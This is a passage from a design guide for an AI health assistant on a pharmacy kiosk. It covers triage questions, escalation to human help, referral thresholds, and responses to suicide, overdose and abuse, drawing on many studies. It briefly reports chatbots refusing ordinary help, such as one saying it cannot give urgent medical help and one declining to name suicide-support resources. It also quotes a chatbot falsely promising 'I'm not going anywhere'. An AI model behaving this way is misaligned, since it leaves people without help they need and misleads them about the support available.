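Some replies were misleading for other reasons. In two of the 30 conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In another, it fixed on an incidental mention of Saudi Arabia. One model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in the UK. (A kiosk has no excuse for that last mistake, since its operator knows where it stands.)

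The participants were not ill and were describing someone else's symptoms from a page. A frightened visitor might give a better or worse account. But the participants had all the facts in front of them and still left out important ones, so an operator shouldn't count on visitors to volunteer what matters, and the assistant has to ask for it.

### Evidence from newer models

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three it tested. One of its co-authors, a GP, argued in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. The evidence for that is mixed, and little of it comes from observing what real users decide. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found ten studies of chatbots for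 symptoms and self-care and reported that most of the evidence consisted of people's own accounts of how they used and perceived the chatbots.

The largest newer study supports asking questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an assistant to discuss their own symptoms. One version let the user lead, as ordinary chatbots do, while the other four questioned the user. The researchers then checked whether the assistant's five most likely diagnoses included the one the user reported receiving from a clinician.

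The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. Versions built around the standard questions of a medical history scored 77.5%, and versions in which the model chose its own scored 72.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and the study measured the assistant's accuracy rather than whether people went to the right place afterwards. It therefore doesn't overturn the Oxford study's result, but it suggests a remedy for half of the problem that study found.

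More recent models still tend to give advice before asking questions. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four cases that begin with a vague, misspelled message. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice before learning anything more in 9 of 12 first replies. For a sore leg that later turned out to be swollen on one side after a long journey, all three suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a blood clot. They did better when the first message sounded alarming, such as "chest hurt".

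Hua and colleagues then added a short system prompt telling the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. Home-care advice appeared in 9 of 12 first replies without this prompt and in none with it. But the models still missed the most important fact in one case. A simulated patient who thought he had food poisoning was a diabetic who had skipped his insulin, which can be fatal. He revealed facts only when a model asked for them. His diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the prompt and in none of three with it. The sample is tiny and the patient was itself a language model, but the results give an operator good reason not to rely on a general instruction to "ask relevant questions".

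None of these studies repeats the Oxford design with a 2026 model and real people, so nobody can say how large the gap is today.

### Which facts to ask for, and in what order

Many requests, such as the one about hay fever tablets and drowsiness, need no questions. For the rest, a sensible rule is to ask a question only if two plausible answers would lead to different advice. The table lists the facts that most often change the advice, roughly in the order the assistant should ask for them.

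| Fact | An answer it can change | How to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of an emergency | An indigestion remedy becomes a call for an ambulance | One short list that fits the complaint, with "yes", "no" and "not sure" |
| Who the patient is, and their age | The paracetamol dose for a child | "Who is this for?", then an age or an age band |
| Onset | A headache that began within seconds needs far more urgent care than one that built up over a week | "Did it start suddenly?" |
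| Severity, and whether it is getting worse | Vomiting is more dangerous if the person can't keep water down | Ask what the person can no longer do |
| Long-term conditions | Vomiting is an urgent problem for someone who injects insulin | Name the conditions that matter for this complaint |
| Medicines and allergies | St John's wort can weaken the contraceptive pill | Mention injections, inhalers, herbal products and anything taken today |
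| Pregnancy | Ibuprofen is usually unsuitable | Ask only if the answer depends on it |

The assistant should ask about red flags first because the answers can make every other question unnecessary. If a man with a tight chest says that he is sweating and the pain has spread to his arm, the assistant should escalate without asking for his age or medicines. Asking about red flags first also protects visitors who leave early, since they will at least have seen the question about an emergency.

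The order of the questions should be somewhat flexible. A fever in a baby under three months old needs urgent assessment even if the baby seems fairly well, so when a parent mentions a fever, the child's age can be a red flag and the assistant should ask for it in the first question.

The table omits sex on purpose, because routinely collecting such details gives the model more chances to go wrong. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three low-cost models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision, varied who the patient was, and reports that the urgency ratings differed. The assistant should ask whether the patient could be pregnant when that matters, and otherwise should not ask about sex.

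The assistant might need four questions for a visitor who types that he has been throwing up and suspects food poisoning. It first asks whether he has severe stomach pain, unusual breathing, confusion or blood in his vomit. The second question is who is ill and how old they are. The third is whether that person has diabetes, is pregnant or takes any regular medicine, including injections. The fourth is when the vomiting began and whether fluids stay down. The third question names diabetes and mentions injections, instead of asking about "major medical conditions", because the diabetic patient in Hua and colleagues' test called his illness a "sugar problem".

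Ordinary software should keep the list of required questions for each common complaint and check that the visitor has answered them before the assistant gives any advice. Infermedica, which makes symptom checkers, divides the work in a similar way. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fixed reasoning engine selects the questions in the company's chatbot and a language model turns the user's words into standard medical terms.

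That translation step makes mistakes too. In Infermedica's internal checks of 2,500 messages, about a quarter of the terms it extracted were wrong (73% precision). The assistant should therefore repeat the decisive facts to the visitor before relying on them: "This is for a three-year-old who last had paracetamol at 6 pm. Is that right?"

Where a question appears on the screen also affects whether people answer it. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, watched people discuss their own health questions with several Google prototypes. When one prototype put its questions inside or after long answers, only one participant in ten answered them directly, and another took them for "rhetorical questions". When a different prototype asked its questions before giving any answer, all ten participants replied. A kiosk should show one question at a time, in large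 type, with nothing else to read.

### Missing answers, doubtful answers and questions for someone else

Visitors will skip questions, guess or not know the answer. How the assistant proceeds should depend on how much harm the missing fact could do.

If the likely harm is small, the assistant can state its assumption and answer. "This applies to adults who are not pregnant" is enough for general advice about a mild cold. The assistant should state the assumption at the start, because participants in the Oxford study often overlooked useful information in the middle of a conversation.

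Sometimes one answer is safe in every plausible case. A visitor of any age can cool a minor burn under running water, so the assistant can say this while it asks how large the burn is.

If the right answer depends on the missing fact and a mistake could do serious harm, the assistant should defer. Suppose the mother can't tell whether her husband has already given the child paracetamol. The assistant can't assume he hasn't, since a second dose too soon could be an overdose. It should tell her to give nothing more until she has phoned him, and direct her to a pharmacist or a nurse line if she can't reach him.

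The assistant must never treat "not sure" as "no" when it asks about red flags. A visitor who isn't sure whether he is short of breath might be, so the assistant should ask something easier to judge, such as whether he can finish a sentence without stopping for air.

Some of a visitor's answers may not fit together. If a visitor says a two-year-old weighs 40 kilograms, one of the numbers is probably a typing error, or the visitor has used pounds. The assistant should point out the mismatch and ask once more. If the answers still conflict, it should withhold any dose and defer. The assistant also can't check whether a visitor is a nurse, so it should not give someone who claims to be one anything it would withhold from other visitors.

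People also ask on behalf of others. In Marecka and colleagues' data, about 2,700 of nearly 117,000 completed sessions on Infermedica's public website, or 2.3%, concerned children under 12, and an adult presumably typed most of them. The true share of visitors asking for someone else must be higher, because the logs don't show whether a man entered his own symptoms or his daughter entered them for him.

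Someone asking for another person may not have seen the symptoms, or may play them down. Hua and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, in which relatives or friends in some scenarios minimised the symptoms. When they did, the advice in borderline cases shifted markedly, mostly towards less urgent care. So the assistant should ask what the patient is doing, rather than how worried the visitor is, and whether the patient is with them. If not, the visitor can't check the patient's breathing, so the assistant should suggest phoning the patient, or calling an ambulance if the visitor has already described what sounds like an emergency.

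### The cost of asking

Every question gives a visitor another reason to leave, and an unfinished interview might help less than a quick, imperfect answer. Infermedica's logs offer some support for this. People finished 73% of sessions with its structured questionnaire, which took a median of 4 minutes 25 seconds, but only 54% of sessions with its chatbot, which took 8 minutes 21 seconds. The chatbot collected a median of 36 medical findings, compared with 32 for the questionnaire. Users chose which version to try, so the chatbot may have attracted more people who were just curious. But four more findings are a small gain for four more minutes, especially at a kiosk, where people stand and others may be waiting.

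In the comparison, the version with closed questions and fixed choices was faster, and more people finished it. Both versions asked many questions, so the result does not show that questions themselves drive people away. A kiosk can use the same format for the facts it needs and save free text for the opening message.

People may also tolerate more questions than designers expect. Eight of the ten participants in Sayres and colleagues' first study preferred the prototype that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. In a later study, 130 people compared an ordinary chatbot with one that asked more questions. They found the questioning version more helpful and better suited to their situation, but had no clear preference on ease of use or efficiency. These volunteers had set time aside, though, and a kiosk visitor may be less patient. Three or four questions seems a reasonable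 limit for most complaints, though no study has tested that number at a kiosk.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. To answer each question, the visitor must enter something personal on a public machine, and a person who came because the kiosk was anonymous may not want to type that she is pregnant or takes HIV medicine. The assistant can often avoid asking by showing a warning instead, such as "Don't take this if you are pregnant or have a stomach ulcer." The visitor can check whether it applies to her without disclosing anything.

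A warning works only if people notice it and recognise themselves in it, and the Oxford transcripts give little reason for confidence that they will. A warning is good enough for a question about a throat lozenge. When missing it could cause serious harm, the assistant should ask directly whether it applies, briefly explain why it needs to know, and include "I'd rather not say" among the choices. A visitor who chooses this should still get the part of the answer that is safe for everyone.

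### The teenager's question

When a teenager asks about emergency contraception without giving their age, the assistant has only the typed question to work from. It can give a useful answer without finding out how old they are.

The most important fact is how long ago the sex took place. Community Pharmacy's *Pathway for Emergency Hormonal Contraception decision making* (2023), a guide for pharmacists, begins by asking whether more than 120 hours have passed. Within that limit, the three main methods are the levonorgestrel pill, the ulipristal pill and the copper coil, which a clinician fits in the womb. NI Formulary's *Emergency contraception*, prescribing guidance from Northern Ireland, gives a limit of 72 hours for levonorgestrel, preferably taken within the first 12, and 120 hours for ulipristal. The coil is the most effective method, but FPA's *Your guide to emergency contraception*,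 a leaflet for patients, notes that people may need to take a pill as well if nobody can fit the coil immediately.

Choosing between the emergency contraceptive pills requires more information. NI Formulary suggests considering a double dose of levonorgestrel for people who weigh more than 70 kilograms or have a body mass index (BMI) above 26, and for those who take certain medicines that speed up the breakdown of hormones. The Royal Australian College of General Practitioners' *Emergency contraception* gives a BMI of 30 as the point at which weight may matter. Recent use of hormonal contraception also affects the choice. The assistant should leave these questions to the pharmacist, who has to ask them anyway, so that the visitor doesn't have to type the answers in a doorway.

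It can therefore answer at once, with no questions:

> Emergency contraception can work for up to five days after sex. Pills work best if you take them as soon as possible. One type of pill is for the first three days and another works for up to five. A copper coil, fitted at a clinic, is the most effective option. A pharmacist or sexual health clinic can help you choose, whatever your age.

The assistant can then offer to list the remaining options if the visitor enters how long ago they had sex. If the visitor enters six days, the assistant should not say it is too late for emergency contraception. Clinicians can sometimes fit a coil up to five days after the earliest likely date of ovulation, so the visitor should contact a clinic promptly and ask about a pregnancy test.

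Age mainly affects who may supply the treatment and what they must do first, and those rules vary by place. In England, a health professional can provide contraception to someone under 16 without telling a parent if they judge that the young person understands the decision, but they must consider whether the patient is at risk. In the United States, shops can sell levonorgestrel to people of any age without a prescription, but ulipristal requires one, and states differ on when minors need a parent's consent. The rules and the medical guidance also change. The UK's specialist guideline, FSRH's *Emergency Contraception* (2017), was last amended in April 2026. The operator needs a page of local rules and guidance that a clinician and a lawyer have checked, with a date for its next review.

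It is better to show everyone who asks for emergency contraception a line about where to get help if they did not want the sex or felt pressured than to ask their age. A 12-year-old who needs emergency contraception may be a victim of abuse, which is a reason to ask. But the assistant can't verify the answer, nobody is there to act on it, and the question might frighten off the person who most needs help. If the visitor mentions force, or says they are 12, the assistant should connect them to a person who can protect them.

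The assistant should not promise confidentiality on anyone else's behalf. It can explain what the kiosk stores and suggest that the visitor ask the pharmacist or clinic what they keep private before giving any details.

The visitor also needs somewhere to go tonight. The helpline listed in FPA's *Emergency Contraception* closes at 8 pm on weekdays and 4 pm at weekends, and the pharmacy behind the kiosk is shut. The assistant should give the address of the nearest pharmacy that is open now, or the time the one behind the kiosk opens in the morning.

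## When and how to escalate to human help

In an emergency, the assistant should end the ordinary conversation and get the visitor to a person as fast as it can. Chatbots have failed at this in basic ways. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve long conversations from the Oxford trial. One participant opened by asking for urgent medical help, and the model replied that, as a chatbot, it could not provide any. Another asked whether the problem needed attention that day, and the model apologised for finding no relevant information. A much better model could give the same replies if an operator writes "never give medical advice" into its system prompt.

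### From red flag to human contact

Ordinary software should run the escalation, so that it happens the same way each time, whatever the model would have written next. It has six steps:

1. Detect the red flag. The software checks every message, because a visitor may mention the decisive fact in a third or fourth reply.
2. Stop the ordinary conversation. The unfinished answer, the remaining questions and any suggested remedy disappear from the screen.
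3. Give one clear instruction, such as "Call an ambulance now", in large type.
4. Offer the fastest human contact that is working at that moment, and show the kiosk's address beside it, since a caller may not know where they are.
5. Keep the instruction on the screen. The timer that normally clears a session must not remove it while the visitor may still be there.
6. Act if the visitor stops responding.

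Language models have difficulty giving a single instruction. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.5 what to do about feeling dizzy. The reply advised sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of signs that would justify calling an ambulance, and ended with four questions. All of it was reasonable, but a dizzy person would have had to read to the end to find out what to do next. The kiosk's emergency screen should therefore show fixed text that a clinician has approved, with nothing from the model.

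The last step is the hardest to design because a kiosk can't easily tell a visitor who has collapsed from one who has run outside to find help. A sensor that detects whether someone is still in front of the screen would help. After perhaps 15 seconds of silence, the kiosk could ask aloud whether the visitor needs an ambulance. After another 15 seconds, it could open a line to a remote member of staff, who can listen and speak to the visitor. If there is no remote staff member, a loud alarm may at least bring a passer-by. An automatic ambulance call makes sense only if the visitor has already described an emergency and the sensor suggests they are still there. The operator should arrange this with the ambulance service beforehand. These intervals are guesses that the operator will need to adjust on site.

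### Comparing the channels

A kiosk may have several ways to reach a person, and they suit different emergencies.

| Channel | Best use | Weakness at a kiosk |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency number | Any threat to life. The call handler can send an ambulance and explain first aid | The visitor needs a phone, unless the kiosk has its own line |
| Call button | Visitors who cannot type or do not know the local number | Useless if it rings in an empty shop |
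| On-site alarm | A visitor who has collapsed | Brings people without training, and may endanger someone hiding from an abuser |
| Crisis line | Suicidal thoughts without an injury or overdose | There may be a queue, others may overhear, and the line cannot treat a poisoning |
| Remote nurse | Unclear cases, where hearing the visitor's voice would help | Limited hours, and a dangerous delay if the visitor already needs an ambulance |

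A pharmacy kiosk's call button has to reach someone who can answer. At night, it should connect to the emergency service or a staffed remote line, because no one would be behind the counter to hear a bell. The software should also check that a line is open before offering it. The kiosk should never display a message that help is coming until a person has confirmed it.

If no channel is staffed, the assistant has to admit it plainly:

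> Nobody is watching this screen, and this kiosk cannot make calls. Call the emergency number on your phone now, or ask anyone nearby to call. You are in the pharmacy entrance at 12 High Street.

For a visitor without a phone, it can add the nearest place where people are awake, such as an all-night petrol station, but that is poor help for someone with chest pain. An operator who can't provide a working phone line should switch off conversations about symptoms while the building is empty and leave only a notice like this one.

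### How likely an emergency has to be

The assistant will rarely be certain that a visitor is in danger, so it needs a rule for acting on a suspicion. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes such a rule for doctors, who can use a treatment's benefits and risks to calculate how probable a disease must be before they should treat it.

The same reasoning works for referrals. Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_miss the cost of missing one, and C_false the cost of sending someone who didn't need to go. A referral is needless whenever there is no emergency, so referring costs (1 − p) × C_false on average. Not referring costs p × C_miss. Referring is therefore the better choice when

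p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The probability of an emergency at which the assistant should escalate depends only on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. If it is 50 times worse, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and if it is ten times worse, about 9%.

Each thing the visitor reports moves the probability up or down. A symptom's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the symptom is among people who have the emergency than among people who don't. The software converts the probability to odds, multiplies the odds by this ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose a visitor starts with a 1% risk, which is odds of 1 to 99. A red flag with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%. This takes the visitor from below the 2%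 threshold to well above it.

The same red flag would not justify an ambulance for everyone. If the starting risk is 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of 5 raises it only to about 0.5%, so each complaint needs its own list of red flags. The software also shouldn't multiply the ratios of several symptoms as if they were unrelated. Sweating and nausea often occur together, so the second raises the risk by less than its ratio alone would.

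### The man with the tight chest

The man in the pharmacy entrance asked for an indigestion remedy. Suppose that 1% of visitors who ask for one are having a heart attack or something equally dangerous, and that his symptom, tightness in the chest since dinner, has a likelihood ratio of 5. The probability that he is having such an emergency is then 4.8%. The 1% and the 5 are only illustrations, and a clinician would have to supply real numbers.

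Out of 104 men like him, five would be in danger and 99 would not. Sending all of them to hospital causes 99 units of harm, one for each needless trip. Sending none causes 250 units, since each of the five missed emergencies counts as 50. The assistant should therefore tell him to call an ambulance, even though he probably has indigestion.

It also shouldn't ask about sweating or breathlessness first. To bring him back under 2%, his answers would have to cut the odds by about 60%, and "no" to both questions can't do that, because many people have heart attacks without either symptom. His answers are still useful to the call handler, who can ask for them once he is on the line. The screen could show:

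> Chest tightness can be a sign of a heart attack. Press the red button now to call an ambulance. Then sit down and stay here.

The message leaves out antacids, because a man who feels slightly better after taking one may go home. It also leaves out aspirin, which call handlers sometimes recommend, because he may be allergic to it or have a bleeding disorder.

If a missed emergency were treated as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the same man's probability of an emergency would fall below the resulting 9% threshold, and the assistant would question him further before mentioning an ambulance. The message he sees depends on this ratio, and the model will supply one by default if nobody chooses it.

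### How often chatbots misjudge urgency

The best-known measurement is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York. They tested OpenAI's consumer health product in the month it launched, using 30 scenarios they wrote in two versions each, with and without findings such as blood tests. Three doctors agreed on the right level of care. The researchers also varied the patient's race, sex, obstacles to care and reassurance from relatives, which produced 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to an emergency department.

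In the cases with one clearly correct answer, the model under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged non-urgent cases in 83 of 128 responses (64.8%), mostly by one level, and sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

The 51.6% figure comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the product on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient. It seems to have done poorly with patients who were getting worse but did not yet look desperate. In the asthma case, it mentioned a warning sign in the blood results but discounted it, partly because the patient was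 "still speaking in full sentences". If a kiosk asks visitors whether they can finish a sentence, it should therefore treat "no" as a warning sign but not assume that "yes" means they are safe.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect typical use, since the product is built for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. The company also said that only a limited number of users had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

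*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) offers some support for that objection. The researchers gave five newer models the asthma case and either made them choose a letter from A to D or let them answer freely. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. However, the researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and language models had generated the researchers' scenarios. On the original Mount Sinai prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants.

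The letter format is also realistic for a kiosk, because the software needs a signal to switch to the emergency screen and the obvious way to get one is to ask the model for a label. An operator who does this should test whether the labels match what the same model recommends in free text.

Other tests cover more illnesses and more models. CARE-Bench uses 269 patient messages reconstructed from real consultations, some deliberately incomplete. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric cases, from routine worries to emergencies. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* covers tools that include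 conventional symptom checkers.

| Test | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues (CARE-Bench), 11 models with a short safety instruction | 9.8% to 56.9% of urgent messages | 0.5% to 16.5% of other messages received urgent advice |
| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 3 chatbots | 8% to 22% of 50 high-risk responses each | 5.3% to 7.3% of all responses |
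| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 15 chatbots | 5.5% of emergencies (23 of 415) | 53.8% of routine cases |
| *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, several tools | 2% to 17.2% of assessments | 8% to 29% of assessments |

Comparing the rows is not a reliable way to rank these systems, because the studies define errors differently and include different shares of emergencies. Within each study, though, error rates vary widely between models. In CARE-Bench, GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases (9.8%) but raised the most false alarms (16.5%), while HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, missed 56.9% and raised almost no false alarms. The psychiatric test found a similar trade-off, as chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more overall. All 15 chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they set the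 cutoffs between levels.

### Who should set the costs

A model can miss an emergency because it doesn't recognise the danger, or because it recognises the danger but sets the threshold for referral too high. To tell these apart, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, took the Mount Sinai cases and asked each model, in separate queries, how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care and what the patient should do.

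The models ranked the cases well, assigning the higher probability to the emergency in 95% to 99% of random pairs of one emergency and one non-emergency. Their decisions varied much more. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, whereas GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms.

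An operator can thus improve a model's behaviour by stating the costs in the system prompt, but the only emergencies in this analysis are the same two illnesses as before. The smallest models barely responded to the instruction unless they reasoned at length first, and the Claude models changed their behaviour less than the researchers asked. Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so a model's "2%" may not mean that two such patients in a hundred are in danger. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that self-rated confidence did not help identify missed emergencies either, because the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

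Yamin and colleagues suggest that local clinicians state the ratio they want and review a sample of cases, so that software can find the cut-off that works best for a particular model. That is sensible, but a threshold as low as 2% needs a large sample. If 1% of visitors have an emergency, a thousand reviewed conversations will contain only about ten emergencies.

No single ratio suits every place. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of language model triage in Nigerian primary care, assigns a missed emergency a penalty of 50 in a scenario where hospitals have room for more referrals. In another, where hospitals are nearly full, it penalizes over-referral more and missed emergencies less. The ratio could also reasonably differ between a kiosk next door to a hospital and one two hours away.

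The operator shouldn't choose the ratio alone, because a missed emergency could bring it a lawsuit, while the ambulance service, the hospital and the visitor pay for a needless trip. This conflict of interest will tend to make the operator refer too many people. It would be better if the operator's senior clinician proposed a ratio, the ambulance service, the local emergency department and some likely users commented on it, and the operator recorded the decision and its reasons. The model's developer should have no say, and nobody should accept the default simply because it came with the model.

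Sending everyone to hospital would reduce missed emergencies at the kiosk but cause harm elsewhere. An ambulance sent to a man with hay fever is unavailable to someone in cardiac arrest. Hua and colleagues cite research that links crowded emergency departments with delayed care and worse outcomes, and other research in which clinicians who received too many alerts began to override them. Visitors might similarly ignore a kiosk that escalates too often. In one study in the systematic review, 53% of the patients whom a tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, although we can't tell from this figure alone how many of them needed to go.

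The formula leaves out some of this because it gives every needless referral the same weight, although the tenth on a busy night does more harm than the first. If a kiosk starts referring far more people than its operator expected, the operator should therefore recheck the ratio, even if each referral followed the rule.

### Fixed rules or the model's judgement

The kiosk needs a way to detect red flags in users' messages. One option is a fixed rule, such as a list of phrases or a set of required questions with fixed consequences. Clinicians can inspect such a rule in advance, as they can the checklists among the FDA's examples. But a phrase list that contains "chest pain" will miss "an elephant sitting on me" and may flag "no chest pain".

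Carefully written rules can also miss emergencies. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compares ChatGPT and Gemini with the rule-based symptom checker of NHS 111, England's urgent care service. Both chatbots classified all five emergencies correctly. The NHS checker missed one, acute glaucoma, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, and offered a call with a nurse. But it classified every non-emergency correctly, while both chatbots overstated the urgency of a kidney infection. The comparison included too few cases to reliably estimate how often each approach fails.

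A model understands odd phrasing and misspelling better, but irrelevant details can sway it, such as the emotional tone in which a frightened visitor may well write. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' messages in a more emotional or more hesitant tone, or changed the patient's gender, and compared five older models with doctors. In cases where most doctors gave the same advice for both versions, the doctors' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and that of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, fell by 13.

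Making a model more consistent doesn't solve under-triage. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) set a commercial model to give nearly identical answers each time, and it still under-triaged Japanese descriptions of red-flag symptoms.

Either the rules or the model should probably be able to start an escalation, and neither should be able to cancel one. Suppose the rules miss 20% of emergencies and the model misses 10%. If their errors were unrelated, only 2% of emergencies would get past both. The real figure will be higher because unusual descriptions are hard for both. False alarms also add up, so rates of 5% and 10% could combine to about 14.5%. The operator has to account for that combined rate, and for occasional pranks, when setting the threshold.

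The model should not be able to cancel an alarm, because ChatGPT Health identified the warning sign in the asthma attack and then discounted it. The same mistake could happen if the man with the tight chest replies that it must have been the curry. A visitor can always decline help and walk away, but the emergency screen should stay up until they do.

### Suicidal statements

Chatbots now respond far more reliably to an explicit suicidal statement than to the user's later refusals of help. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In 99.7% of them, the first reply recommended outside help. The simulated user then refused it, up to ten times. Some chatbots stopped recommending help after a single refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually still recommended it after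 the tenth. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

Just repeating the advice to get help isn't a good answer either. Only 2% of the replies that urged the user to get help asked what was stopping the user. Chatbots that stopped urging early tended to present themselves as the user's support instead. After one refusal, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That would be untrue on a kiosk, because the session ends when the screen clears. Nepal and colleagues point out that nobody has established how persistent a chatbot should be.

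Once a visitor mentions suicide, ordinary software can keep a button for the crisis line on the screen until the session ends, so the model doesn't have to repeat the referral if the conversation moves on. If the visitor declines to call, the model can ask once what would make calling easier. Someone without a phone can use the kiosk's handset, and someone afraid that the call will bring the police can ask the crisis line about its policy before giving a name.

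The same division of work would help with a gap that *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) measured. Clinicians wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and set out what a good reply should contain. In 35.3% of the conversations where one of the 25 models fully recognised the crisis, it still left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. In most of those conversations the model offered some other route to a person, but in 5.5% it offered none.

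Indirect statements are harder to recognize than direct ones. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested chatbots with simulated teenagers. Instructing the chatbots to keep the user's age in mind cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but chatbots given that instruction still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time.

An automatic banner can also be unreliable. ChatGPT Health has one that links to the American crisis line, and Ramaswamy and colleagues saw it in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when his message described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when it also included normal blood results. A kiosk's trigger should respond to the suicidal statement whatever else the message contains, and the operator should test it on messages with irrelevant details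 added.

The assistant should refuse to discuss methods of suicide but still help the person asking. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) makes this distinction after an experiment on eight models, in which some refusals came from general mechanisms for declining harmful requests. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes an earlier RAND study in which ChatGPT declined to name the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. After such a refusal at a kiosk, a visitor might leave without learning where to get help.

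The reply should be short and lead to a person:

> That sounds very hard. You can talk with a trained listener now by picking up the handset. Have you taken anything or hurt yourself tonight?

If the visitor says yes, or says they are about to act, the assistant should direct them to the emergency number instead. It shouldn't attempt counselling, which some American states restrict anyway. People waiting behind the visitor can read the screen, so this message should appear in ordinary type under a neutral heading such as "Talk to someone now", with the sound off. The screen for chest pain should be easy to notice, because a bystander who sees it could save the visitor's life.

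### Overdose

The studies above cover suicidal thoughts in much more depth than overdose, so the advice here rests mainly on general medical practice. Someone who has taken a dangerous amount of a medicine may feel well at first. Paracetamol, for instance, can damage the liver for a day or more before the person becomes seriously ill. The assistant shouldn't wait for symptoms before escalating to human help, even if the person says they feel fine.

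If the overdose was deliberate, the visitor needs emergency medical care first and a crisis line afterwards. If it was accidental and the person has no symptoms, a poisons line or a remote nurse can often decide what to do, provided someone answers straight away. This would apply to the mother at the kiosk if she found that her child had already had a double dose of paracetamol. The assistant should tell the visitor to have the packet ready, because the call handler will ask what the person took, how much and when.

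An overdose of opioids, such as heroin or strong painkillers, can slow or stop a person's breathing. If a visitor types that a friend outside won't wake up, the assistant should tell them to call an ambulance, use naloxone (a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses) if there is any nearby, and stay with the friend. A pharmacy could keep naloxone in a cabinet beside the kiosk, with instructions on the door.

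Shame or fear of the police may keep people from calling. In *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose opioid use as a focus group topic on the risks of language models in public health, partly because stigma makes the crisis worse. The assistant shouldn't ask why anyone took the drug or add a warning about its legal status. It also shouldn't let anyone argue it into giving advice on using drugs. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed more often on substance misuse when the simulated teenagers objected to a limit.

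### Abuse and threats to other people

The kiosk's alarm can endanger someone who lives with a violent partner. The partner may be standing beside them or may check their phone later, so the assistant should make no sound, show no heading about domestic violence, and avoid sending a text message. It can ask, "Is it safe to read about this here?", and offer a button that immediately replaces the page with the pharmacy's opening hours.

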